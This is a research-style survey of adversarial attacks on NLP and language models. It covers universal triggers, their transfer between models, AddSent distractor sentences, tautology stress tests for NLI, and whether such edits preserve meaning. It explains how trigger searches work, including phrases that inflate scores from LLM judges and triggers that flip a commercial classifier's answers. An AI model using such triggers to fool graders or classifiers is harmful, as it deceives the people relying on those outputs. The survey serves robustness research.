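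The particular answer in a trigger matters little. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" in the trigger for "where" questions, the trigger succeeded on 49.2% of them, slightly more than before. Substituting a different violent phrase in the trigger for "why" questions raised its success rate from 31.6% to 44.5%. The surrounding words thus lead the model to select almost any phrase of the right kind.

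Triggers may work because the model has learned which words tend to appear near answers. "Because", for instance, is the word most strongly associated with the text just before the answer to a "why" question. Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation by building 20 triggers for each question type from strongly associated words. Even the best were hardly more effective than the answer alone, and the best one for "why" questions never worked on BiDAF. Some words in the successful triggers never appear near answers of that type in SQuAD. Word associations therefore explain at most part of the triggers' success.

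Word order also matters, but more for some types than others. Shuffling the words around the target answer reduced the average success rate of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7%, while that of the "where" trigger fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%. Moving the triggers from the start of the paragraph to the end slightly raised the success rate of the "why" trigger but cut that of the "who" trigger from 34.4% to 13.5%.

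The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and added the triggers again. Earlier research had found that reading comprehension models often give the same answer when a question is shortened this way. BiDAF gave the planted answer to 100% of the shortened "who", "when" and "where" questions and to 96.0% of the "why" questions.

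This suggests that the model selects a phrase of the type that the question word calls for, such as a place for "where". Given only "Where?", the model chose the planted "new york" every time, even though the paragraphs often contain other places. That choice is not exactly a mistake, since a bare "Where?" has no single correct answer. With complete questions, the triggers succeeded less than half the time, presumably because the other words often outweighed the match in type and led the model back to the relevant sentence.

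### Shared embeddings and transfer

Li and colleagues examined what two models must have in common for a trigger to transfer between them. They combined three architectures with several sets of pretrained embeddings, which they left unchanged during training. The architectures were an LSTM, a convolutional network (which looks at short runs of words) and a self-attention network (which relates every word to every other).

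Some models are easier to fool than others, so Li and colleagues divided each trigger's success rate on a new model by the success rate of a trigger made for that model. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, a trigger found on an LSTM with GloVe embeddings scored 0.73 on a self-attention network that also used GloVe, but 0 on one that used FastText embeddings. They conclude that triggers transfer best between models with the same embeddings.

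The film review results fit this conclusion less well. Triggers transferred well between GloVe and FastText models, with scores from 0.70 to 1.00, but poorly between these models and those with embeddings from BERT, a pretrained language model that takes context into account. Triggers from the GloVe and FastText models scored at most 0.12 on the BERT models, and triggers from a BERT model scored at most 0.10 on the GloVe and FastText models.

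Li and colleagues also report that self-attention networks without pretrained embeddings resisted triggers better than the other two architectures on all three datasets. But with GloVe or FastText embeddings, a trigger made the self-attention network misclassify every film review in the test. Pretrained embeddings can therefore cancel out the architecture's advantage.

### Transfer to newer models

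Some triggers from smaller models still worked on the larger language models of 2023 and 2024. In *LinkPrompt*, Xu and Wang (2024) searched for triggers on RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, with the same replacement rule and beam search as Wallace and colleagues. They had no access to the tasks they later attacked, so they used general text with one word hidden. They looked for triggers that stopped the model from guessing that word, and favoured those whose words go together.

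They then added some of these triggers to inputs for GPT-3.5-turbo in six classification tasks. The success rate, here the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, ranged from 24% for short film reviews to 64% for fake news. The 64% is weak evidence because the model was right on only 54.9% of the fake news items without a trigger. Random guessing would get about half right, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses that any change could upset. Xu and Wang also report no result for random words on this model. Guessing is less of a concern for the short film reviews, where the model's accuracy without a trigger was 92.5%.

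Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, attacked language models that grade other texts. The attacker adds a phrase to a summary or a dialogue reply to raise its score. The search, which needs no gradients, builds the phrase one word at a time, trying every word in a vocabulary and keeping the one that most increases the average score. On FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, four words raised the average score of dialogue replies from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5.

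Raina and colleagues then tested the same phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases for dialogue replies transferred well, especially when the models judged how well a reply continued the conversation. They were less effective when the more powerful models judged overall quality, and results for summaries were mixed. Shorter phrases worked better on GPT-3.5 than longer ones. Raina and colleagues suggest that the later words may be too specific to FlanT5-xl, which would match what happened when Wallace and colleagues deleted words for the ELMo model.

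By 2026, the original method had little effect on general-purpose models. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Average scores across nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions rose by 0.4 points.

Triggers from a new search, run separately for each model, lowered the scores by 40.2 points on average. This search doesn't use correct answers or a target output. It takes an ordinary instruction and notes which token the model would most likely begin its reply with. If ŷ is that token, u the instruction and s the added text, the score of s is

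log p(ŷ | u) − log p(ŷ | u with s).

A high score means the added text made the model's usual first token much less likely. A small language model learns to generate phrases of up to 32 tokens that score well, and the best one becomes the trigger for all inputs.

Wallace and colleagues chose a trigger for its average effect on many inputs, whereas this search scores each phrase on only one instruction. The resulting triggers still lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The loss averaged 40.2 points and ranged from 20.5 for Llama-3.1-8B to 66.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. It also depended on which model proposed the phrases. The five other proposers tested produced smaller average losses, the lowest being 11.6 points.

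Of the failures that annotators reviewed, 88.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's were very short replies and 96.8% of Mistral-7B's were long and off topic, rather than plausible wrong answers. Wu and colleagues plan to share the triggers only with vetted researchers, so most readers cannot check whether any of them amount to a new instruction, such as a request for a brief reply. If some do, the model may have been following the changed input correctly.

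They did not test whether a trigger found on one of the four models works on another. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studied only one model, Jev, but tested whether a trigger found for one task works on another. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and users define the task by writing a question. They cannot see the model's gradients, so the search for triggers uses only these probabilities. It makes random changes to a short text, such as swapping or inserting words, and keeps the versions that most increase the average probability of "no" on ten documents. To keep the trigger from changing the correct answer, Liu and colleagues banned words that name the subject of the question, such as "sport" or "team" when the question is whether an article is about sports.

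The resulting triggers, one for each dataset, changed Jev's answer from "yes" to "no" on 43% of new documents. The rate was 67% for patents and 10% for AG News. A neutral note of the same kind did not change any answers.

One trigger came from a search run on a dataset of scientific papers, where the question was about computer science. On five other datasets with different questions, the trigger changed 90% to 100% of the answers. The search favored any text that made "no" more likely, so it may have found a trigger that pushes Jev towards "no" whatever the question is.

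## When can text be added without changing the right answer?

AddSent relied on crowdworkers to confirm that each distractor left the old answer correct. For some tasks, part of that question can be answered by logic alone, without reading the added text. The answer depends on the task and, in NLI, on whether the text is added to the premise or the hypothesis. The table assumes the added text is consistent with the text it joins. In the NLI rows, the premise is "Anna has a black cat."

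| Text added to | Answer before | Answer after | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI premise | Entailment | Entailment | Hypothesis "Anna has a cat": adding "She lives in Leeds" changes nothing |
| NLI premise | Contradiction | Contradiction | Hypothesis "Anna has no pets": the same addition changes nothing |
| NLI premise | Neutral | Any of the three | Hypothesis "Anna has a dog": "She has a dog too" makes it entailment, "The cat is her only pet" makes it contradiction |
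| NLI hypothesis | Entailment | Any of the three | "Anna has a cat" stays entailment with "and it is black", but becomes neutral with "and it is old" and contradiction with "and it is white" |
| NLI hypothesis | Contradiction | Contradiction | "Anna has no pets and she lives in Leeds" |
| NLI hypothesis | Neutral | Neutral or contradiction | "Anna's cat is old" stays neutral with "and lazy", but becomes contradiction with "and white" |
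| Passage in reading comprehension | A span | The same span, sometimes with a rival | "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903." When did she win one? Adding "She won another in 1911" gives a second answer |
| Film review | Positive or negative | Either | "A delightful film, until its dreadful second half" |

### Premises and hypotheses

The NLI rows differ because each label depends on the situations in which the premise is true. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in all of these situations, and contradicts it if the hypothesis is false in all of them. If the hypothesis is true in some and false in others, the pair is neutral.

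A statement added to the premise rules out some of the situations in which the premise is true. If the premise entailed the hypothesis, the hypothesis was true in all of those situations, so it is still true in the ones that remain. Likewise, a contradicted hypothesis was false in all of them and stays false. A neutral hypothesis is true in some situations and false in others, so the addition may change the right answer by removing every situation of one kind.

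A statement added to the hypothesis leaves the situations alone but makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy. If p is the premise, h the hypothesis and s the added statement, then

p entails "h and s" exactly when p entails h and p entails s.

Adding "and it is old" to the hypothesis changes the label from entailment to neutral, because the premise about Anna's black cat gives no information on the cat's age. A contradiction stays a contradiction, because adding a claim can't make a false hypothesis true. For the same reason, a neutral hypothesis can never become an entailment, but it can become a contradiction, even if the premise contradicts neither part alone. For example, the premise "Anna has exactly one pet" is neutral on whether she has a cat and on whether she has a dog, but it contradicts "Anna has a cat and a dog".

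If the added text contradicts the premise, the combined premise cannot be true. In classical logic, it then entails every hypothesis and its opposite, so the three labels no longer exclude each other. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) includes this case in a test for language models. Each problem has a chain of rules such as "If X0 then X1", the fact that X0 holds, and a question about the last link. The correct answer stays "true" when up to 128 unrelated rules such as "If Y0 then Y1" are mixed in, but becomes "indeterminate" when an added rule contradicts a link in the middle of the chain.

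Logicians call reasoning monotonic if new premises never overturn a conclusion. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) rely on this property in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* when they require that irrelevant text leave the answer to a deduction problem unchanged. The labels in NLI datasets are looser because they record what most annotators would conclude. For example, annotators accepted that "Two dogs are running through a field" entails that there are animals outdoors. Adding "The field is inside a covered stadium" doesn't contradict the premise, but it puts the dogs indoors. The rules in the table are therefore strictly valid only for conclusions that don't depend on background assumptions, such as the assumption that a field is outdoors.

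They also apply only to additions that stand as separate statements. The word "nobody", one of the universal triggers for NLI, can become part of the hypothesis and reverse its meaning.

Software testers use similar rules, called metamorphic relations, to find errors without knowing the correct answers. Each one specifies how the output should respond when the input changes in a certain way. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 of them from 44 papers and ran 36 on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Two closely match the logic above. If two premises each entail a hypothesis, the premises joined together should also entail it, and if a premise entails each of two hypotheses, it should also entail the hypotheses joined together. The models broke the first rule in 2% of tests and the second in 1%.

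### Passages and reviews

In reading comprehension, adding text that is consistent with the passage can't make a fact in the passage false, so an answer that followed from the passage still follows. For example, suppose the passage says Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903, and the added text says she won another in 1911. "1903" is still a correct answer to "When did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize?", but "1911" is now correct too. A SQuAD-style test would mark "1911" wrong because it accepts only the original span.

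Some answers depend on what the passage leaves out. If a passage mentions that Lena won a race in May and the question is when she last won one, most readers will answer "May" because they assume the passage lists all her wins. Adding "She won another in June" contradicts nothing in the passage, but it changes the correct answer to "June". The same can happen with questions about how many there were, which was the first or who was the only one. For these questions, it isn't enough to check that the added sentence is consistent with the passage.

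Cho and colleagues' collection includes relations in which adding an irrelevant sentence should leave the answer the same. In their tests across three tasks, adding a random sentence to the end of the input changed the answer in 11% of cases. These changes may not all be mistakes. When they inspected 967 violations of their 36 relations by hand, they judged only 62% to be real errors by the model. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little.

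Sentiment has no rule of this kind, because every added opinion counts toward the overall sentiment. Even an addition that doesn't contradict the review can reverse its class, since one person can love a film's first half and hate its second. As in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests with hostile remarks, testers can predict only the direction of the change. Under one relation in the collection, a text should become more positive when someone adds positive words. Under another, if one text is more positive than a second, it should remain so after someone adds a random sentence to each. Neither relation determines whether a mixed review still belongs in its original class.

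### Tautologies as a limiting case

A tautology is a statement that is true in every possible situation, so adding one to a premise or hypothesis doesn't change when that sentence is true. In propositional logic, "p and True" is equivalent to p. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) used this fact to build attacks for NLI in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. If p entails h, then "p and True" also entails h, and the same holds for contradiction and neutrality. The original words stay in place, both sentences are true under the same conditions as before, and the correct label can't change, so in this strict logical sense an added tautology meets all three standards of sameness.

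Naik and colleagues considered Jia and Liang's method unsuitable for NLI because it would not preserve the relation between premise and hypothesis. The logic above supports them most clearly when text is added to the hypothesis. The premise about the two dogs entails "There are animals outdoors" but not "There are animals outdoors and three cats are asleep in a barn." Adding a sentence about the cats to the premise would usually do no harm, although it could change a neutral pair to entailment or contradiction. Naik and colleagues also objected that a distractor sentence lowers scores without revealing which weakness caused the drop, and that premises and hypotheses are usually one sentence each.

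They chose their tautologies after examining 100 errors of a strong model on MultiNLI, an NLI dataset that covers many genres of text. In 29% of these errors, the model seemed to rely on how many words the two sentences shared. It tended to answer "entailment" when they shared many and "neutral" when they shared few. In 13%, a word such as "not" had pushed it towards "contradiction", and in 3% a very long premise seemed to distract it. Three tests imitate these conditions:

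- word overlap, which adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis;
- negation, which adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis;
- length mismatch, which adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.

One altered hypothesis reads "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true." The table gives accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score about 33%. The first two models are networks that read a sentence in both directions. The other three are pretrained transformers, which Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) put through the same tests in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*.

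| Model | Original pairs | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |

The stacked BiLSTM had the best original score of the six models that Naik and colleagues tested, and lost between 26 and 35 points. All six wrongly answered "neutral" more often. For the model with gated attention, such answers made up 32.9% of errors on the original pairs and 84.7% on the word overlap test. The negation test was meant to provoke wrong "contradiction" answers, but it produced more wrong "neutral" answers instead. Naik and colleagues concluded that the extra words did more damage by reducing word overlap than "not" did by suggesting a contradiction.

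This mistake is partly reasonable. A model that treats "true is true" as one more claim, about which the premise gives no information, will answer "neutral". That answer would be correct for almost any other addition to an entailed hypothesis, but such a model fails to recognise that "true is true" needs no support from the premise.

The results for transformers partly fit this explanation. They lost only two or three points when the tautologies were in the premise, where adding an ordinary consistent statement would also leave entailment and contradiction unchanged. XLNet lost about 20 points when a single "and true is true" was added to the hypothesis. On the negation test, over 90% of BERT's and XLNet's errors were "neutral" answers to entailment pairs. RoBERTa mostly made the opposite error, answering "entailment" for neutral pairs, which the explanation doesn't cover.

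When Aspillaga and colleagues added more copies of the tautology to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy unexpectedly rose again, and with five copies it was almost back to its original level. Five copies reduce the overlap between the sentences more than one does, so low overlap can't be the main problem for this model. Perhaps the repetition made the added words easier to identify as filler.

### Tautologies and later models

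The evidence from later models is less direct. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) ran Naik and colleagues' stress tests on general-purpose models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 78.3%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 80.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 84.3%. On ordinary pairs from SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' dataset, the three scored between 87% and 91%. The stress tests come from MultiNLI instead of SNLI and include other problems, such as spelling errors, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the tautologies.

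Hoppe and colleagues isolated the effect better. They put one, two or four irrelevant sentences in front of true-or-false logic problems. Some of these sentences were tautologies, such as "True is not false." The prompt warned the models that the text might contain irrelevant details. When seven models answered in plain language, average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74% for every type of added sentence.

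The same models did worse when they had to translate each problem into formal logic for a theorem prover. With tautologies added, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77% to 53% and GPT-4o-mini from 84% to 79%. Adding Wikipedia sentences instead lowered their scores by only five and two points, respectively. The models tended to skip natural sentences that were hard to formalise, but they tried to translate the tautologies. They often used symbols for "true" and "false" that the required notation didn't define, so the prover couldn't parse the result. Hoppe and colleagues substituted a random answer in these cases, so much of the loss came from broken translations rather than faulty reasoning.

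In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2025 on several changes that preserve logical relations. A program applies each change to a problem written in formal logic, and a language model translates the result back into English. Some changes affect the premises, for example by adding an irrelevant but consistent one or repeating an existing one. Others affect the conclusion, which serves as the hypothesis, by joining it to a true statement with "and", joining it to a false one with "or", or negating it twice.

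Editing the premises changed the answers of six models in 16.3% of cases on average, and editing the conclusion changed them in 33.8%. The rates were 19.1% and 39.2% for GPT-5.2, and 10.6% and 29.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The transformers of 2020 showed the same imbalance, but in the six-model test both groups include edits that add no new statement. GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 235 of the 600 cases with an edited conclusion, and 200 of the 600 used double negation. Even if all 200 double negations changed its answer, so did at least 35 of the other 400 edits, which added a true or false statement.

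### Grice and the point of a pointless remark

The logical argument leaves out how people read. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by following certain maxims, such as being relevant. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners usually look for a point that would explain it. For example, the tautology "A deal is a deal" contains no information, but someone who says it after a customer asks for a refund is clearly refusing.

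By this reasoning, a reader may also look for a reason that "and true is true" was added to "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true." They could take it as emphasis that the claim is certain. If the premise supports the claim only weakly, that reading might lead someone to change their label from "entailment" to "neutral". The tautology would then change what the reader takes from the sentence, even though the literal meaning stays the same.

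Naik and colleagues raised a version of this objection, citing Grice. They worried that unnatural sentences might make the task harder for people too, so they asked three annotators to label some of the altered pairs. The annotators' labels matched the originals for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs, which the researchers describe as similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Only two of 100 sampled altered pairs were ungrammatical, and the added words did not cause the errors.

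This is a good reply as far as labels are concerned. Even if the tautology caused every disagreement, changed labels would explain at most 9 of the 27 points that the stacked BiLSTM lost on word overlap, and 15 of the 26 it lost on length mismatch. The true share is probably much smaller, because people disagree about ordinary pairs too. But Naik and colleagues don't report how well people agreed on the negation test, where every model in the table did worst. They also didn't ask whether readers thought the added words made an extra point, so the check is better evidence that the labels stayed the same than that the meaning did.

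Zhou and colleagues instead checked whether the English translations matched the formal logic. They sampled 360 of the changed answers, had GPT-5.4 flag any translation that might not match, and inspected the 54 flagged cases by hand. They found four bad translations, plus one case in which their software had misread the model's answer. This confirms that the logic was nearly always intact, but not that people would read both versions the same way. One altered conclusion was "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one." The last clause is false, so removing it doesn't change the logic, but in conversation an absurd alternative like this usually signals that the speaker is certain of the first part, as in "He'll be late, or I'm a Dutchman."

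## Do distractor sentences change the meaning of the passage?

Unlike a tautology, a distractor sentence usually adds information to a text, as Jia and Liang acknowledge. They consider a paraphrase, which rewords a text but keeps its meaning, the closest counterpart in language to an invisible change in a picture. But accurate paraphrases are hard to generate automatically because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they chose "perturbations that do alter semantics". They still count their examples as valid because the added sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer.

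AddSent changes the meaning of a copy of the question so that the sentence it adds to the passage leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, one passage says that Tesla was to study in Prague, and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" AddSent changes the name and the year, then uses the fake answer "Chicago" to produce "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." If it had only paraphrased the question, the new sentence would have said that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880, contradicting the passage.

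As in the example of the two bakeries, the distractor adds a claim to the passage, which changes the meaning of the whole but not the correct answer. The added claim is often false. One distractor reads "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", and another gives the share of nitrogen in the atmosphere of Mars as 21.8%, when the real figure is under 3%. A false distractor can still be compatible with the correct answer, because a false claim about Mars doesn't contradict the passage's information about Earth.

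### Validity and closeness

Jia and Liang define an adversary broadly, as a function that takes a paragraph, question and answer (p, q, a) and returns new ones (p′, q′, a′). A human reader must judge the new example valid, and it must be somehow "close" to the original. Without the second requirement, an attacker could substitute an unrelated, harder example, and the test would no longer show whether the model still answers correctly after small changes.

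Jia and Liang (2017) count an attack that adds a sentence as valid if the sentence is compatible with the correct answer, meaning that the two don't contradict each other. This is slightly too generous, because a compatible sentence can supply a second correct answer. For example, if the passage says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the question asks which Nobel Prize she won, an added sentence saying that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry is compatible but also answers the question. When Jia and Liang checked examples by hand, they used a stricter test and looked for sentences that a reader could take as answering the question.

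They never define closeness, either as a limit on the length of the added text or as a distance between two passages. Jia's doctoral dissertation, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), repeats the requirement in the same words. It also compares distractors to minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one small respect. But this comparison is between the distractor and a sentence that would answer the question, so it doesn't measure how far the longer passage is from the original.

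A precise definition may be out of reach. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe what a distance would need for closeness to guarantee the correct label. For any input x, every input x₁ with the same correct label would have to be closer than every input x₂ with a different one:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

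The number of added words doesn't show whether the meaning of a passage has changed. If a passage says that a bakery opens at seven, adding the five words "Correction: it opens at eight" changes the correct answer, while adding a twenty-word sentence about a bakery in another town does not. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the task. With such a distance, anyone could label a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example, provided there was an example of each class. The proof is about classification, but the bakery example shows the same difficulty with answers to questions. Measuring how close the altered passage is to the original therefore can't replace a separate check that the correct answer is still the same.

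### How well people did

Jia and Liang gave each passage and question to three crowdworkers, who copied the answer from the text. Jia and Liang then scored the majority answer, or a randomly chosen one if all three differed. Human F1 was 92.6% on the original passages, 79.5% with AddSent and 89.2% with AddOneSent.

Much of the 13.1-point loss in people's scores with AddSent comes from taking the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, rather than from distractors misleading people. People occasionally make mistakes on any passage, so more attempts mean more chances to record one. Suppose each group of three crowdworkers has a 7% chance of a wrong answer, for reasons unrelated to the distractor. The chance that at least one of five independent groups answers wrong is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. The score would then fall from 93% to about 70%, even if all five passages were identical.

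The actual drop was smaller, probably because mistakes cluster on the same hard questions and some questions had fewer than five versions. Models that always give the same answer to the same input don't make random slips, so scoring the worst of several attempts penalizes people more than these models.

AddOneSent avoids the problem by using one sentence chosen at random. It lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the sixteen models' scores by an average of 28.8. Even if people lost all 3.4 points because the added sentences changed the correct answer, such changes could explain only a small part of the models' loss. According to Jia, a later ensemble of BERT models scored 91.5% on the original passages, about one point below people, but its scores of 61.1% with AddSent and 70.7% with AddOneSent were both more than 18 points below people's scores on the same tests.

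People also made different mistakes from the models. When people got a question right before the sentence was added and wrong afterwards, their new answer came from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models. That 27.3% could include both readers fooled by the distractor and readers who correctly noticed that it answered the question.

Jia and Liang inspected 100 random failures of the BiDAF ensemble and found one in which the distractor really answered the question. AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the question's meaning much the same, so the fake answer contradicted the correct one. The crowdworkers who were supposed to reject such sentences had missed it. Invalid examples should be most common among failures, because a model that correctly gives the distractor's answer is counted as failing. The rate among all examples is therefore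 probably lower than 1%.

Some of the valid distractor sentences depend on a fine distinction. For a question about the "Kalven Report", a crowdworker edited the distractor to discuss "The statement Kalven cited". This is compatible with the passage only because a statement that Kalven cited is not the report.

Nobody measured how well people answer questions when AddAny text is added, because its search needs too many queries to run on human readers. The search does nothing to prevent contradictions, but Jia and Liang found none in another 100 failures. In their example for the question about Tesla's move, the added text "tesla move move other george" led the model to answer "george". This string can hardly contradict the passage because it makes no clear claim. It probably changes the information in the passage less than a fluent distractor does, even though it looks much stranger.

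The human results are good evidence that adding distractors usually doesn't change the correct answer. They are weaker evidence that people read the distractors carefully, because readers can easily dismiss a sentence about hamsters at the end of a geography article as out of place.

### Why the position matters

An added sentence can also change what the original sentences mean. Suppose a passage reads "Tesla reached Prague in 1880. He never enrolled at the university." If the sentence about Tadakatsu goes between these two, "he" seems to refer to Tadakatsu, which changes the answer to who never enrolled. This happens even though the original words are all still there and the distractor on its own doesn't contradict them.

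Jia and Liang add their distractor sentences at the end of the passage, which preserves coreference, the link between a pronoun and the name it stands for. Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse inserts distractors at random positions, where they can break that link. Jia and Liang's human results therefore don't show that AddSentDiverse's examples are valid, even when the distractors are similar.

### Overstability or oversensitivity?

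*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) provides definitions that can be used to test Jia and Liang's diagnosis of overstability. Let x be an input that the model f handles correctly, x̃ an altered version of x, and O the output that people judge correct.

- The model is oversensitive if f(x̃) ≠ f(x) although O(x̃) = O(x).
- The model is overstable if f(x̃) = f(x) although O(x̃) ≠ O(x).

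(Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of example "fickle" and "obstinate".)

If x is the Super Bowl passage with its question, the model is oversensitive, because the sentence about Jeff Dean changes the model's output but not the correct answer. Niu and Bansal (2018) classify their tests similarly in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. "Should-Not-Change" tests use edits that should leave a chatbot's reply the same, such as swapping two neighbouring words. "Should-Change" tests use edits that should change the reply, such as turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee". Adding a distractor sentence would be a "Should-Not-Change" edit.

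If x is instead a single sentence that answers the question, such as "Quarterback John Elway was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII", the distractor is an altered version of x. The model is overstable in this case because it still accepts the altered sentence as an answer.

A reading comprehension model can therefore be both overstable and oversensitive. It has to choose among candidate answers, and if it is overstable when it judges each one, a new candidate can displace the correct answer. This makes the model oversensitive to additions to the passage.

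Overstability explains the errors caused by AddAny less well. A model that picks "george" from "Tesla move move other george" has made a worse mistake than overlooking a changed name or date, because the string is not a slightly altered version of a sentence that answers the question.

Later papers use the terms in both ways. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading comprehension test, has an over-stability subset with trap sentences that resemble the question and an over-sensitivity subset with paraphrased questions. Its baseline models' scores fell more on the trap sentences. But *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) lists Jia and Liang's distractors among "semantics-preserving perturbations", although Jia and Liang describe them as changing the passage's meaning. The phrase is accurate only if a passage's meaning is just its answer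 to one question.

### Changing the question instead of the passage

Welbl and colleagues tested for overstability, which they call undersensitivity, by altering the question instead of adding text. They searched for altered questions that made the model more confident in its original answer, even though the passage no longer supported that answer. They had trained the model, BERT, on a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, so it could also reply that there was no answer.

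In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and then rename it "San Mateo". When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT gave the correct answer with a probability of 98%. When the question was about Robert Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline, BERT still answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 99%.

With the largest search budget in the main comparison, replacing names produced such a question in 54.7% of cases. Replacing other words did so in up to 95%. However, in samples of 100 successful attacks of each type, 51% of those that replaced other words produced a well-formed question for which the old answer was wrong, compared with 84% of those that replaced names.

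The Oppenheimer question and the Jeff Dean sentence may exploit the same weakness. In both cases, the model accepts a sentence that does not match the question. The passage about Fort Caroline contains nothing about Oppenheimer, so the model should drop its old answer, but it keeps it. The Super Bowl passage still contains the correct answer, but the model replaces it with a worse one.

If so, training on altered questions should also help against distractors. Welbl and colleagues added such questions to BERT's training data with "no answer" as the correct output. The success rate of attacks that replace names fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. F1 also rose from 66.0% to 70.3% on AddSent and from 74.9% to 76.5% on AddOneSent, although the extra training data contained no distractor sentences.

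This supports Jia and Liang's diagnosis, but the gains were modest, and exact match on AddOneSent rose by 0.1 points. On the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, the model got better at identifying them, but its F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1% to 72.2%.

### Avoiding both errors

Training a model to resist one error can make the other worse. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a classifier for handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, it was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than a set amount. But changes within that limit can turn one digit into another. When the researchers made such changes by hand, the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the new images.

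Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in natural language inference. They trained BERT on sentences with random synonym substitutions, which should leave the label unchanged. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36.6% to 10.6%. Antonym substitutions should change the label, so an antonym attack succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. The success rate of these attacks rose from 57.5% to 63.3% for BERT and from 55.9% to 67.2% for RoBERTa.

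The trade-off depends on the method and the type of edit. Another defence reduced BERT's synonym figure to 21.7% and left the antonym figure almost unchanged, at 56.5%. The researchers found no significant trade-off when they tested negation instead of antonyms on the same dataset.

They also developed a method that addresses both errors by training the model to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. For BERT, the success rate was 25.7% for synonyms and 34.3% for antonyms. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, though the synonym rate is well above the 10.6% from training on synonyms alone.

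These experiments replaced words, but added text could create the same conflict. A model that learned to ignore everything after the original passage would not be misled by the sentence about Jeff Dean, but it would also miss the new information in "Since Monday, the bakery on Mill Street has opened at eight". A test made up only of distractors would not reveal this problem.

Large language models still make both errors. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed names and reworded numbers in maths problems without changing the problems' meaning. The three open models they tested changed their answers in 28.8% to 45.1% of cases.

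In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested for the opposite error, missing a real change in meaning, by swapping key words such as "max" and "min" in 50 programming problems. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted to the new meaning in only 54% of cases. Ismailov and Asanova counted any program that failed the original problem's tests as a reaction. Some of those programs may just have been wrong, so the models may have understood the change even less often.

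## Do universal triggers change the meaning of the input?

AddSent changes a name or a date in the distractor sentence it adds so that the original answer stays correct. The search for a universal trigger has no such safeguard. It rewards any word that pushes the model towards an output that was wrong for the original input, even if the word changes the input's meaning and makes that output correct.

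The risk that a trigger changes the input's meaning is most serious in natural language inference (NLI). Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of every hypothesis in SNLI. When the word was "nobody", the ESIM neural network's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.49% to 0.03%. But suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis becomes "Nobody there are animals outdoors." The hypothesis is now ungrammatical, so readers have to guess what it means. Readers who treat "nobody" as a slip will still answer "entailment", but those who think the writer meant to deny that anything is there will answer "contradiction", as will a model that treats the sentence as a denial.

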